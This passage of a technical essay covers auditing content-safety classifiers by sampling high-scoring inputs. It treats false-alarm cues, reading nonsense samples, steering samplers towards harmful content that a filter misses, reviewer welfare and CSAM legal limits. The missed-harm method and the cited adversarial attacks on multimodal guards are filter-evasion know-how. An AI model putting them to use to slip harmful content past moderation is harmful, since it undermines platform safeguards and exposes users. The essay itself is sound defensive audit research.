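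Knopov also trained two networks with a different sampler, which replaces half of the noisy Langevin steps with plain gradient steps. All four runs collapsed between epochs 115 and 132. In the two whose last epoch was logged, accuracy fell to between 12 and 24%. The new sampler showed no overall advantage. On five sets of unfamiliar images, its networks were slightly better on average at distinguishing familiar images from unfamiliar ones (0.708 against 0.702, where 0.5 is chance), but that difference is smaller than the 0.015 between its two runs. It was clearly worse at generating images from noise.

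Differences between seeds can easily look like differences between samplers. When Knopov resampled only the test images, the 95% interval for the new sampler's advantage ran from 0.004 to 0.007, which looks like a small but real gain. When he also resampled the training runs, the interval widened to between −0.005 and 0.016, which includes zero. Two runs per sampler are also too few to show that the samplers are equally good. Knopov estimates that this would take about 12 runs each, or some 680 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

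These networks were trained with an extra generative term that rewarded assigning high probability to real images. Ordinary safety classifiers are trained without this term, so we can't expect the reversals or the collapses to carry over to them. For ordinary classifiers, Knopov's result is only a reason to audit several seeds, and Gomez and colleagues' 30% figure is more direct evidence for doing so.

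## Reading samples that people would not recognise

When chains from different starts agree, the auditor has a sample that represents the target, but it may still look like static or a string of unrelated words. Such a sample matters most if the feature behind its high score also appears in inputs that people send. The auditor can test whether it does, but can't tell by looking at the sample.

### Why samples need not look real

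The purpose of an audit by sampling is to find out what the classifier responds to. If 20 disconnected words score 0.99 for violence, something in those words produced the score, whether or not anyone would write them. The cause can be easier to see in nonsense, because nonsense has no violent meaning that could justify the score.

Making the samples more realistic can hide the cues the classifier relies on. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that image classifiers treat small sets of pixels that look meaningless to people as strong evidence for a category. It argues that a faithful explanation should show those pixels, and that methods biased towards human expectations may mislead users into thinking the model behaves as intended. The pixels came from ordinary benchmark photographs, so a cue that people cannot recognise can still be present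 in real images.

A strong prior could mislead an auditor. If it turns every sample for "violence" into a fluent news report about a stabbing, the auditor can't tell whether the classifier responds to the stabbing or just to the word "knife".

People don't post television static on forums, so the score a classifier gives it may never affect anyone. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, also argue that classifiers learn to tell their categories apart, but not necessarily to recognise inputs that belong to none of them. A confident answer about an unrecognisable image is therefore less direct evidence of where the classifier draws the line between categories.

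This point applies less to safety classifiers. A network that must choose between "0" and "1" has no right answer for static, but a safety classifier should label it "safe", because that category covers everything that isn't harmful. Flagging static is therefore a false alarm, though perhaps a minor one.

An operator could reasonably leave a classifier unchanged if it responds to unrecognisable samples only under conditions that ordinary inputs never meet. For example, a violence classifier might flag the word "shot" on its own but ignore it in every real sentence. The samples would accurately show how the classifier behaves, but that behaviour would not affect ordinary inputs. The samples reveal a practical problem when the same cue also works inside ordinary inputs, or when someone can gain by submitting nonsense, for example to overwhelm moderators with false alarms.

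### OmniInput: precision by score bin

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, turned the counting of inputs by logit into a way of grading a classifier. Their method has four steps:

1. Use a Wang–Landau sampler to estimate how many of all possible inputs fall into each logit bin, and keep some samples from each.
2. Ask people to score each sample from 0 (nothing like the category) to 1 (clearly in the category).
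3. For each possible threshold, estimate the precision, which is the share of inputs above the threshold that really belong to the category, and the recall, which is the share of the category's real members that score above the threshold.
4. Plot precision against recall.

The precision at a threshold λ is

precision(λ) = sum of r(z) × ρ(z) / sum of ρ(z)

where both sums run over the bins with logit z ≥ λ, ρ(z) is the number of inputs in a bin, and r(z) is the average human score for that bin. A bin with many inputs therefore counts for more than one with few.

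Here is an invented example with three bins:

| Logit | Inputs in the bin | Average human score | Inputs that belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| 10 to 15 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 15 to 20 | 10 | 0.90 | 9 |

With a threshold of 5, the precision is 20,509 / 1,001,010, or 2.05%. This is almost exactly the score of the crowded bottom bin, whereas a simple average of the three scores would give 47%. Raising the threshold to 10 removes that bin, and the precision rises to 50.4%.

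In real networks, the bins can differ much more in size. In the digit network, images become rarer by roughly 60 nats per unit of logit, so a bin one unit lower holds about 10^26 times as many images. Liu and colleagues note that in such cases the precision is approximately the human score of the bin with the most images above the threshold. An auditor who cares about one threshold can therefore read mostly samples just above it.

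These figures treat every possible input as equally likely. An auditor with a realistic prior can use the same formula, with ρ(z) as the prior probability of each bin. If the prior matches the traffic, the precision is then the share of flagged traffic that is correctly flagged.

Recall is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many of all possible images really show a "1". But that number is the same for every classifier, so Liu and colleagues could still compare classifiers by the numerator of the recall formula.

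### What the digit samples showed

Liu and colleagues graded several networks on the digit "1". The convolutional network, whose samples had contained no recognisable digits, had almost zero precision at every threshold. A multi-layer perceptron, a simpler kind of network, scored 99.95% on the test set. People accepted many of its high-scoring samples as ones, although the researchers thought they looked like zeros with the background and foreground swapped. A network can therefore have good precision while using a strange rule that only reading the samples would reveal.

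The best results came from a ResNet trained on digits with random noise added, and its samples looked like noisy digits. A ResNet trained to generate digits gave more visually distinct samples, with fairly good precision but low recall.

Automatic measures can save effort, but they can disagree with human readers. Liu and colleagues tried the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely a set of images resembles real ones, where lower is better. At its four highest logits, the noise-trained ResNet's samples got human scores of 0.83 to 0.90 and FIDs of 360 to 376. The convolutional network's samples got human scores of 0 but slightly better FIDs of 346 to 365. FID uses the features of another neural network, and nobody had checked whether those features are meaningful for static. An auditor who asks a language model to read the samples takes a similar risk, and should first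 check that the model can find a planted cue.

Human readers aren't perfectly consistent either. Three people scored the same samples, and how much they disagreed depended on the network. They didn't disagree about the convolutional network's static. For the perceptron, with 40 bins, the precision–recall curve settled once people had scored 40 to 50 samples per bin, or about 2,000 in total. That is enough to estimate the shape of the curve, but individual bins remain uncertain. Even if none of 50 independent samples from a bin belongs to the category, the true share in that bin could be as high as 6%.

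### The sentiment classifier

The result closest to text moderation comes from Liu and colleagues' DistilBERT classifier of film reviews. They read about 200 of its 66-token samples from each of 15 bins. One text with a logit of 7, which is strongly positive, began "positive dazzling textual quilt" and continued with dozens of unrelated words. Texts of 10 tokens also had high scores without making sense, including one that contained "incredibly refreshing" and another that contained "brave searing vivid".

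The researchers concluded that the classifier relies mostly on positive keywords and doesn't account for grammar or sentence structure. They describe its precision as "very low, if not exactly zero", despite its 91% test accuracy.

The keyword explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. All five long texts printed in the paper have "dazzling textual" as their second and third words, so they probably come from nearby steps of the same chain and are worth little more than one independent sample. The short texts are more varied and give better support. The conclusion also comes from reading the samples rather than from changing words in real reviews. A classifier that relies on "dazzling" would work well for most reviews and make errors only on ones like "hardly a dazzling film".

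The near-zero precision also depends on what the readers were asked to judge. A string of compliments isn't a review, so it doesn't count as a positive review. If the question were whether the words are more positive than negative, many readers would agree with the classifier. Before anyone reads a sample, an auditor of a safety classifier needs to write down what counts as harmful, including whether a string like "knife blood attack lamp" is violent. Ordinary test sets have the same problem. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for language models, finds that a notable share of the classifier's apparent false alarms have debatable labels.

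Liu and colleagues say their findings are specific to the networks they trained and are meant to demonstrate the method. They left out an ordinary ResNet digit classifier because of known sampling problems, and chose DistilBERT partly because larger language models would be too slow to sample. They also tested a ResNet that distinguished aeroplanes from cars with 93.34% accuracy. Its samples had vague shapes but were generally uninformative, which again implies a precision near zero. A Langevin-like sampler produced similar images, so the result is probably not specific to their own sampler.

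### From a sample to a finding

After reading the samples, the auditor may suspect that the classifier relies on a particular cue. To confirm this, the auditor has to show that the cue changes how the classifier labels ordinary inputs.

Some safety classifiers seem to have weaknesses of this kind. *GLiGuard* reports false alarms on harmless prompts containing "charge", "punish" or "burn it down". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attempts to hijack a language model. A classifier called Granite flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. For WildGuard, the rates were 0.88% and 2.65%. But the two groups contain different prompts, so something other than the number of trigger words could have raised the rates. A controlled test avoids this by changing only the trigger words in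 a prompt.

The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Remove near-duplicates, group the remaining samples by shared words or visual features, and count how many separate chains each group appears in.
2. Compare the samples with draws from the prior alone. If a word appears in 30% of the samples but 0.1% of the prior draws, the classifier is favouring it. If it appears in 30% of both, it comes from the prior.
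3. Describe the suspected cue precisely enough for someone else to apply it, such as "the word *blade*" or "a black background covering at least two-thirds of the image".
4. Collect ordinary harmless inputs that played no part in forming the suspicion. Make one version of each with the cue and a control version with a similar change that leaves the cue out.
5. Run the classifier on both versions and compare the verdicts pair by pair.

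The control is needed because almost any edit can move a borderline input across the threshold. A good control for a word is another word of the same kind that fits the same sentence and is about as common and as long. For an object pasted into a photograph, the control could be a harmless object of the same size and brightness in the same place.

Samples that look like static may contain nothing a person could name, but the auditor can average many of them to look for a faint shared pattern. If each pixel is equally likely to take any value from black (0) to white (1), its standard deviation is 0.29. Averaging 500 independent images reduces this to 0.013, so a region 0.05 brighter than the rest will stand out. The auditor can then test the pattern by adding it faintly to harmless photographs, using a copy with shuffled pixels as the control.

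This test keeps the meaning harmless and changes the vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight safety classifier whose developers kept the topic and kind of vocabulary of harmful requests but changed the intent. They made 155,769 harmless requests this way as training data, to stop the classifier from treating every mention of "malware" or "chlorine gas" as unsafe. An auditor can also use such pairs to test a classifier. If it flags both requests in a pair, it is probably responding to the topic or vocabulary rather than the intent.

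There are also ready-made collections of harmless prompts with alarming words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses one called XSTest, which includes "how to kill a Python process?". Such collections are useful for words people already suspect, so sampling is more useful if it suggests words nobody thought to include.

### A hypothetical violence classifier

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor uses six chains to draw 300 samples from a violence classifier. Most are meaningless strings of words, but "blade" appears in 96 of them and "shot" in 81. Both words appear in all six chains and are rare in the prior. The classifier also flags each word on its own.

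The auditor writes 400 harmless sentences for each word and a control version of each sentence. "The mower needs a new blade" becomes "The mower needs a new wheel", and "a lovely shot of the harbour" becomes "a lovely view of the harbour".

| Suspected cue | Flagged with the cue | Flagged with the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blade" | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 16 points |
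| "shot" | 8 of 400 (2%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 0.5 points |

Suppose the classifier flags both versions of 4 sentences, only the "blade" version of 66, and only the control version of 2. If the word made no difference, the 68 sentences with mixed verdicts should split about evenly, so a 66 to 2 split is very unlikely to be chance. The 95% interval for the difference in flag rates runs from about 12 to 20 percentage points. For "shot", a 5 to 3 split could easily be chance.

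Next the auditor finds 50 harmless, real forum posts that contain the cue "blade" and that the classifier flagged. When the auditor replaces "blade" with a neutral word, 38 of them pass. When the auditor replaces a different noun instead, only 5 pass. The word seems to cause most of these false alarms, though something else must also be triggering the classifier in the other 12 posts.

The auditor can now estimate how many extra false alarms "blade" causes. If the forum receives a million posts a day and one in 2,000 is a harmless post containing the word, that makes 500 posts and about 80 extra false alarms a day. The developer should fix this. The classifier also responds to "shot", but the effect on ordinary sentences is very small, so the objection to unrealistic samples is right in that case.

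An auditor who tests many words will also find some false patterns. At the usual 5% significance level, about two out of 40 harmless words will appear to be cues by chance. Retesting the apparent cues on new sentences will remove most of the false ones.

### How training changes the samples

Some classifiers produce samples that people can recognise even without a realistic prior. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) explain that changing an image to raise a standard network's score for a category generally gives a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained network, which has been trained on images altered to fool it, the same process gives an image that resembles the category. They found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by having it classify many noisy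 copies of each input.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, offer an explanation for why adversarially trained networks produce more realistic samples. A slightly altered image that the network misclassifies has a much lower logit for the correct category than the original. Training on such images raises their logits, so logits become high and fairly uniform around real images. A sampler that seeks high logits is then more likely to end up near real images. In an ordinary network, the highest logits in the area around a real image can be well away from the image itself, and the sampler goes there instead.

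Zhu and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers with three strengths of random noise, and all three had almost the same accuracy. With the strongest noise, people could recognise cars, birds and ships in the generated images, but with the weakest they could hardly make out any shapes. Test accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how readable a classifier's samples will be.

Joint energy models, the kind that Grathwohl and colleagues introduced, learn to classify images and to model how probable they are at the same time. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, combined this with adversarial training. Their results on ten categories of small photographs include these:

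| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| Original joint energy model | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| Strongest joint energy model | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| Combination with the best FID | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

The original joint energy model produced fairly realistic images but had almost no resistance to attack. The model trained only with adversarial training was more resistant but produced less realistic images, though its training collapsed at epoch 41, which may have made the images worse. A classifier can therefore have one of these properties without the other.

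The FID depends on the sampler as well as the classifier. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, one adversarially trained network had an FID of 30.74 when the sampler's starting points came from the main patterns of variation in real images, and 177.92 with the starting points used for the other models. A difference that large means the chains have not reached their target, so the pictures partly reflect the starting points. This dependence on the sampler may also explain why Zhu and colleagues got good images from adversarially trained classifiers when Jiang and colleagues did not.

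More generative training doesn't always make a network more like people. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained joint energy models with mixtures of discriminative and generative goals, from purely discriminative (0) to purely generative (1). On all six benchmarks comparing the networks with people, the best mixture was in between. The best value was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of an image as people do, 0.8 for being unsure about the same images, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.6 for the other tests.

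In one experiment, they applied Langevin dynamics directly to images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. In networks with a mixture of at least 0.3, this made the network more likely to classify the image by its shape, as people usually do. It made almost no difference in the purely discriminative network. Most safety classifiers are trained purely discriminatively, so an auditor should expect samples built from local details. But the researchers measured how closely the networks' responses matched people's, and did not ask people to recognise samples.

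Robustness also seems to work best in a middle range. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that a network's gradients look most meaningful at intermediate levels of robustness, and that excessive robustness lowers both accuracy and the gradients' resemblance to what people perceive.

### A better classifier or an easier audit?

There is some evidence that classifiers with recognisable samples are better. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that make sense to people, and the classifiers became more resistant to attack. In *Safety Reconstructed*, a generatively trained safety classifier raised no false alarms on NotInject, but neither did another classifier, ShieldGemma, so this result can't show that generative training was the reason.

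An auditor can make samples more recognisable without improving the classifier. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted it until a network's internal activity matched its activity for a real photograph. When they matched a late stage of the network, people could hardly ever name the object, although the network classified the generated image the same way as the photograph. Adding a preference for smooth images, which acts like a prior, made the results easier to recognise but did not change the network.

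Feather and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the images easier to recognise, but that more robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Something about the training besides the robustness it produces seems to affect recognisability.

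*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to several networks at once can look natural, while those matched to late stages of a single network remain unrecognisable. Combining networks emphasises the features they share and suppresses the quirks of each one. An auditor of a single deployed classifier wants to find those quirks, so the more natural images would be less useful.

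Even classifiers known for producing recognisable images can disagree with people about what an image shows. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers gave conflicting answers. Ten people then chose between the two answers for each picture. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, while a person's choice matched the majority of the other viewers 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

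The four figures had to average about 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. The experiment showed that none of the four did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between one person and another. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary photographs, since these pictures were made to be contentious, but the gap shows that robust training still leaves many differences from human judgement for an audit to find.

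An auditor comparing two classifiers should use the same prior, starting points and sampler settings for both, and judge them by how much the suspected cues change their flag rates. The cues in recognisable samples need testing too. If the samples for "violence" show clenched fists in red light, the classifier may be responding to the fists or to the red, and the auditor can find out by changing the colour.

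## Looking for harm the classifier misses

The chess remarks and mower blades in the earlier examples are false alarms. Sampling finds these directly, because any harmless input it returns is itself a false alarm. Harmful inputs that the classifier misses have low scores, so the same sampler tends not to return them.

Suppose a forum receives a million posts. They include 1,000 plainly worded threats and 1,000 threats in coded slang, most of which the classifier fails to recognise. If the forum's posts are the prior, the draws for "violence" divide up like this:

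| Posts | Number | Score | Share of draws, β = 1 | Share of draws, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threats | 1,000 | 0.95 | 48% | 99.8% |
| Coded threats | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.04% |
| Harmless posts | 998,000 | 0.001 | 51% | 0.1% |

Coded threats are half of the harmful posts but only 1% of the draws at β = 1. At β = 2, an auditor would have to read more than 2,000 draws on average to see one. To find harm the classifier misses, the auditor has to notice what is missing from the samples or sample from a different target.

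### What an absence can show

A platform's policy usually lists the kinds of content it prohibits, so an auditor can check which of them never appear in the samples. This check can only find missing kinds that somebody thought to list, whereas the samples can reveal false alarms that nobody expected.

A subtype can be missing from the sample by chance alone. If it holds 1% of the target's probability, 300 independent draws have about a 5% chance of containing none of it (0.99^300). If 300 draws from a chain have an effective sample size of 30, the chance rises to 74%.

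An absence is also stronger evidence of a gap when the subtype would appear often if the classifier recognised it. If the classifier scored the coded threats at 0.95, they would make up a third of the draws at β = 1, and 300 independent draws would contain about 98. Finding none would be overwhelming evidence of a gap. But if the forum had only ten coded threats in a million posts, 300 draws would have a 23% chance of containing none even if the classifier recognised them all, and a 97% chance if it scored them at 0.02. Finding none would then raise the odds of a gap only about fourfold.

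An absence can also have causes that have nothing to do with the classifier's score for the subtype:

- **Small volume.** Under a flat prior, a threat that depends on one exact phrase accounts for very few of the possible texts. Gibberish can crowd it out even if the classifier scores the threat at 0.99.
- **The prior.** A language model trained on standard English gives misspelt or coded words a very low probability. The auditor can check this by comparing the prior's log-probability for known examples of the subtype with its log-probability for texts that do appear in the samples.
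- **Poor mixing.** The chains may never have reached the subtype, so the auditor should also start one from a known example.
- **The readers.** Coded slang looks harmless to people who don't know it. Mixing a few known examples into the samples shows whether the readers would notice.

To confirm a gap, the auditor has to run the classifier on labelled examples. For coded threats, these could be 200 pairs, each with the same threat in plain words and in code, checked by people who understand the slang. If the classifier misses 10 of the plain versions and 120 of the coded ones, the gap is real, and the miss rate for coded threats is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53 to 67%. If it catches both versions equally often, coded threats were absent from the sampled inputs for some other reason. Waibl and colleagues' test with ASCII art also compared plain requests with disguised ones.

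### Aiming the sampler at missed harm

A more direct method is to change the target:

target(x) is proportional to p_harm(x) × P(safe | x)^β

The prior p_harm covers only content already known to be harmful. The classifier should flag all of it, so anything it confidently labels safe is a miss. In the forum example, the auditor would restrict the prior to the 2,000 threats and set P(safe) to 1 minus the violence score. At β = 1, coded threats would then make up 95% of the draws instead of 1%.

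If the classifier has several overlapping categories, "safe" should mean a low score in all of them. Otherwise an audit of the hate category would turn up many threats that are not hateful and that the violence category already catches.

These samples show what the misses have in common, but not how often they happen. To estimate the miss rate, the auditor can sample from the harmful prior alone and count how many of those samples the classifier passes. The number of misses found by searching would be misleading, because it grows with the amount of searching. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* similarly notes that in red teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave, a higher number of harmful outputs may mean only that a company has tested more thoroughly.

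If misses are common, an auditor can find them without a Markov chain by drawing from the harmful prior and discarding whatever the classifier flags. With a miss rate of 5%, this yields one miss per 20 draws on average. The Markov chain becomes useful when misses are so rare that this method would take too long.

Finding rare misses also requires a prior with very little harmless content. Suppose 1% of the prior's content is harmless, and the classifier gives this content a 0.99 probability of being safe. If it gives harmful content an average probability of 0.02 of being safe, a third of the samples at β = 1 will be harmless. If that average is 0.001, 91% will be. With a good classifier, the samples may therefore consist mostly of the prior's labelling errors, so people have to check each one before counting it as a miss.

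Posts that users reported and moderators then reviewed are a better source of harmful content than posts the platform removed because the classifier flagged them. The flagged posts will contain few of the kinds of harm the classifier misses. For text, the auditor can also start with comments that people have judged hateful and let the sampler change only a few words. Readers then have to check that the changes haven't reversed the meaning, for instance by turning a threat into a news report about one.

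### A demonstration with shapes, digits and clothes

The closest demonstration of this method, *BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), used simple image classifiers. It left one category out of the prior and sampled images that a classifier confidently assigned to that category, so every such image was misclassified. An audit for missed harm does the same by leaving everything safe out of the prior and sampling inputs that the classifier confidently labels "safe".

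The researchers wanted samples with a chosen confidence *t*, such as 1 for "there is one sphere". Requiring exactly that value would leave the sampler with nothing to follow, because almost every image would have zero weight. They therefore relaxed the requirement and gave each image the weight

p(x) × exp(−(P(x) − t)² / 2σ²)

where P(x) is the classifier's confidence and σ is 0.05. This is the squared-distance target that Nobandegani and Shultz used, with an explicit prior and β = 200. With t = 1 and equal prior probabilities, an image with a confidence of 0.9 gets 14% of the weight of one with a confidence of 1, and an image at 0.8 gets 0.03%.

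An auditor could use *t* in the same formula to choose what kind of miss to look for. With *t* just below the flagging threshold for the harmful category, the auditor would find borderline misses, which the operator could catch by lowering the threshold slightly. With *t* at 0, the auditor would find harmful content that the classifier treats as clearly safe, which a lower threshold would not catch.

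One set of tests used CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-drawn scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. The sampler changed the list of objects in a scene, including their colours and positions, and a program drew the result. With spheres removed from the prior, the sampler found a scene of cubes and cylinders for which the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was one sphere. A map of the pixels that most affected the score highlighted a small red cylinder. When the researchers removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%. In a similar test, the sampler found a scene without cubes for which the classifier was 93.5% confident that there was one cube. Removing a red metal cylinder lowered the confidence to 29%.

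Booth and colleagues trained image generators for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing on every category except one. The sampler changed five numbers, which the generator turned into an image. The classifier labeled some thin 8s as 1s, certain 6s and 9s as 4s, and chunky shoes as bags. The digit results are less conclusive than the CLEVR ones. The researchers chose the objects in each CLEVR scene, so they knew it contained no sphere. But a generator trained on 9s may sometimes draw something that people would call a 4, in which case the classifier would be right. A generator of harmful posts could similarly produce a harmless one.

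When the researchers looked for confident errors, the sampler did not always find them. The samples' average confidence was 0.95 to 0.99 for the ten digits and 0.89 to 0.97 for nine kinds of clothing, but sampling failed for trousers. In CLEVR, average confidence was 0.97 for one cylinder but only 0.55 for two, so many of the two-cylinder samples were not confident errors. They were still useful because the 15,000 test images contained no confident two-cylinder errors.

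A failure like the one with trousers can mean that the classifier makes no such errors or that the sampler can't find them. Booth and colleagues showed how to tell these apart in another experiment. They first searched for digits that were ambiguous to the classifier, using a generator that made sharp images, and rarely found any. They then trained a classifier to be undecided between each digit and the next, and the sampler found ambiguous images for all ten pairs with the same generator. They concluded that the original classifier was rarely undecided about sharp images. An auditor who finds no missed harm can adapt the planted-cue test in the same way, by training a classifier to pass one kind of harmful content and checking whether the sampler finds it.

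They also tested objects the classifier had never seen. They added cones to the CLEVR prior and removed cubes, and the classifier mistook cones for cubes with an average confidence of 0.98. Similarly, an auditor could build a prior around a new kind of harm, such as slang that appeared after the classifier was trained, and check whether the classifier confidently labels it safe.

A more accurate classifier may not make fewer confident errors. Booth and colleagues compared two digit classifiers, one of which had been adapted to the test images. The adapted classifier was more accurate on those images overall (71% against 61%), but it was right less often on 100 hand-labelled samples from each classifier's most confident range (72% against 80%). With so few samples, that second difference could easily be chance. The result is still a reason to repeat the search when an operator replaces a classifier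 with one that scores better on a test set.

None of these experiments used MALA. The program that draws CLEVR scenes supplies no gradients, so the researchers used a random walk with an accept-or-reject test. For digits and clothing they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient through many small steps before each test. MALA is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with one step before each test, so it would probably work when there are only five numbers to change, but the experiments don't show how it would compare.

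On one NVIDIA GeForce 1080 graphics card, each CLEVR step took 3.75 seconds, so a run of 500 samples took about half an hour. Runs of 2,000 samples took about 40 minutes for digits and 65 for clothing. The researchers chose these lengths by rough judgement and computing time, without formally testing whether the chains had converged. The images are real examples of errors, but the proportions of different errors among them are unreliable. The researchers also say that the method works only when the generator takes few numbers as input, which rules out most modern image generators for now.

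An earlier version of the method needed only the classifier's scores, so an outsider could use it. In *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020) used a random walk to find ambiguous digits. With one kind of generator, the walk ended with fewer than ten distinct samples.

Booth and colleagues warn that finding no bad examples "does not mean the system is free from defects", and they worry that such a result will lead people to trust a classifier too much.

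### Handling what the sampler produces

For a real category of harm, the restricted prior generates harmful content. If the search succeeds, it produces harmful posts or images that pass the filter, which would help anyone trying to evade it. The auditor should treat the prior and the samples like details of an unpatched security flaw, restricting access to them and telling the developer before publishing anything.

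People also have to review the samples. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, note that reviewing hate speech or intimate images made without consent can be a substantial psychological burden, and that reliable reviewers may be scarce in specialised fields such as biological weapons. An auditor can reduce the burden by removing near-duplicates before review, blurring images until a reviewer chooses to look, limiting reviewers' hours, and letting them decline a category. Some samples shouldn't be produced in full. For instructions on making a weapon, the auditor can keep the request and leave out the answer.

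The generator may also reproduce its training data. If the auditor trained it on removed posts, a sample could repeat a real threat and the victim's name, and an image could closely resemble a photograph of a real person. Gradients from a classifier may increase this risk, as Nguyen and colleagues' thistle pictures suggest. Before showing samples to reviewers, the auditor should compare them with the training data and withhold close matches. It is safer to do this inside the organisation that already holds the data.

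Suppressing exact copies is not enough when the training data may include images of people who never consented. Suriyakumar and colleagues used adult images from the internet and removed child abuse images with detection software, but they acknowledge that intimate images shared without consent may have remained. They said they would delete all the adult image collections and the models trained on them when the paper was published.

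### Child sexual abuse material

Auditors should not run a sampler for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without specific legal authority. This applies whether they are looking for false alarms or missed harm, because both searches steer a generator towards the category or start from content in it.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the UK regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to detect previously unseen CSAM in content that users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They would make classifiers more important in the UK, because platforms recognise known images by matching digital fingerprints, which doesn't work for new ones.

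According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States whatever the intent and whether or not the attempt succeeds. If so, steering a sampler towards this category could be illegal even if every image it produced looked like static. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues in a New York Times article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that US law doesn't adequately protect well-intentioned testers from prosecution. Stanford researchers recommend that Congress let companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

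In the UK, creating, possessing or distributing CSAM is already a crime, and the government's child sexual abuse material factsheet (2026) confirms that this includes AI-generated images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence had not come into force by August 2026. Once in force, it could cover a generator that an auditor has adapted to search for missed harm.

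Since 29 June 2026, the Act has also let ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. They do not appear to have made any yet, so an auditor can't rely on this defence. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025) explains that, without the defence, companies are legally blocked from testing whether a model can produce this material, or face significant legal risk. Parliament has to approve the regulations, which can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

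Even then, the defence may not cover an audit of a safety classifier. The Act defines testing as investigating whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or can be used to create it. A safety classifier detects such material, so an auditor would need legal advice on whether searching for what it misses counts as testing.

Switching to text doesn't avoid these problems. Hanson (2025) says in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the testing power extends to advice on grooming techniques, and UK law already makes it a crime to possess advice on sexually abusing children. The power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, so an auditor needs to check the law for those categories too.

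Using a generator trained only on lawful images does not solve the problem either. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research showing that removing abuse images from the training data does not fully prevent a model from producing them.

An auditor can ask an organisation that may lawfully hold existing material to run the classifier on it and report only the totals. The organisation could give separate miss rates for different kinds of image without anyone creating new material. The results would cover only the kinds of material already in its collection.

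Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a method that generates no images, although it assesses image generators and not safety classifiers. People often adapt a generator by adding a small file called a LoRA, which changes how the generator behaves. The researchers wanted to find out whether a file had specialised a generator for CSAM:

1. Add the file to the generator and feed in random noise, with no written prompt.
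2. Record the network's internal activity at chosen layers as it processes the noise, without turning the result into an image.
3. Average the activity over many noise inputs.
4. Train a simple classifier to tell from these averages which files came from ordinary, adult or abuse material.

Authorised organisations kept all the CSAM-specialised files, and the researchers never possessed them. The method correctly identified every such file for three generators, but the generators had only 18, 34 and 74 of these files respectively. With no misses among 18 files, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%. For the generator with the most false alarms, the method also misidentified 4.21% of the ordinary files as CSAM-specialised.

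The researchers decided against optimising the noise inputs to improve the method, because this might have led to inputs that would produce abuse images, and the search itself might have counted as intent to generate them. A sampler that follows a classifier's gradients raises the same concern.

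## Comparing sampling with adversarial search and test sets

Setting up a sampler, checking it and reading its output take a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if the samples reveal blind spots that easier methods would miss. The main alternatives are a test set of labelled examples and adversarial search, which uses optimisation to look for a single input that the classifier gets wrong.

### What an auditor learns from each method

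A successful adversarial search proves that an error exists. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made barely visible changes to harmless photographs to try to trigger false alarms in four multimodal guards, which are safety classifiers that judge an image and a message together. The guards flagged almost none of the original photographs but 75.6 to 85.9% of the altered ones. Images altered to trigger one guard triggered each of the others less than 4% of the time.

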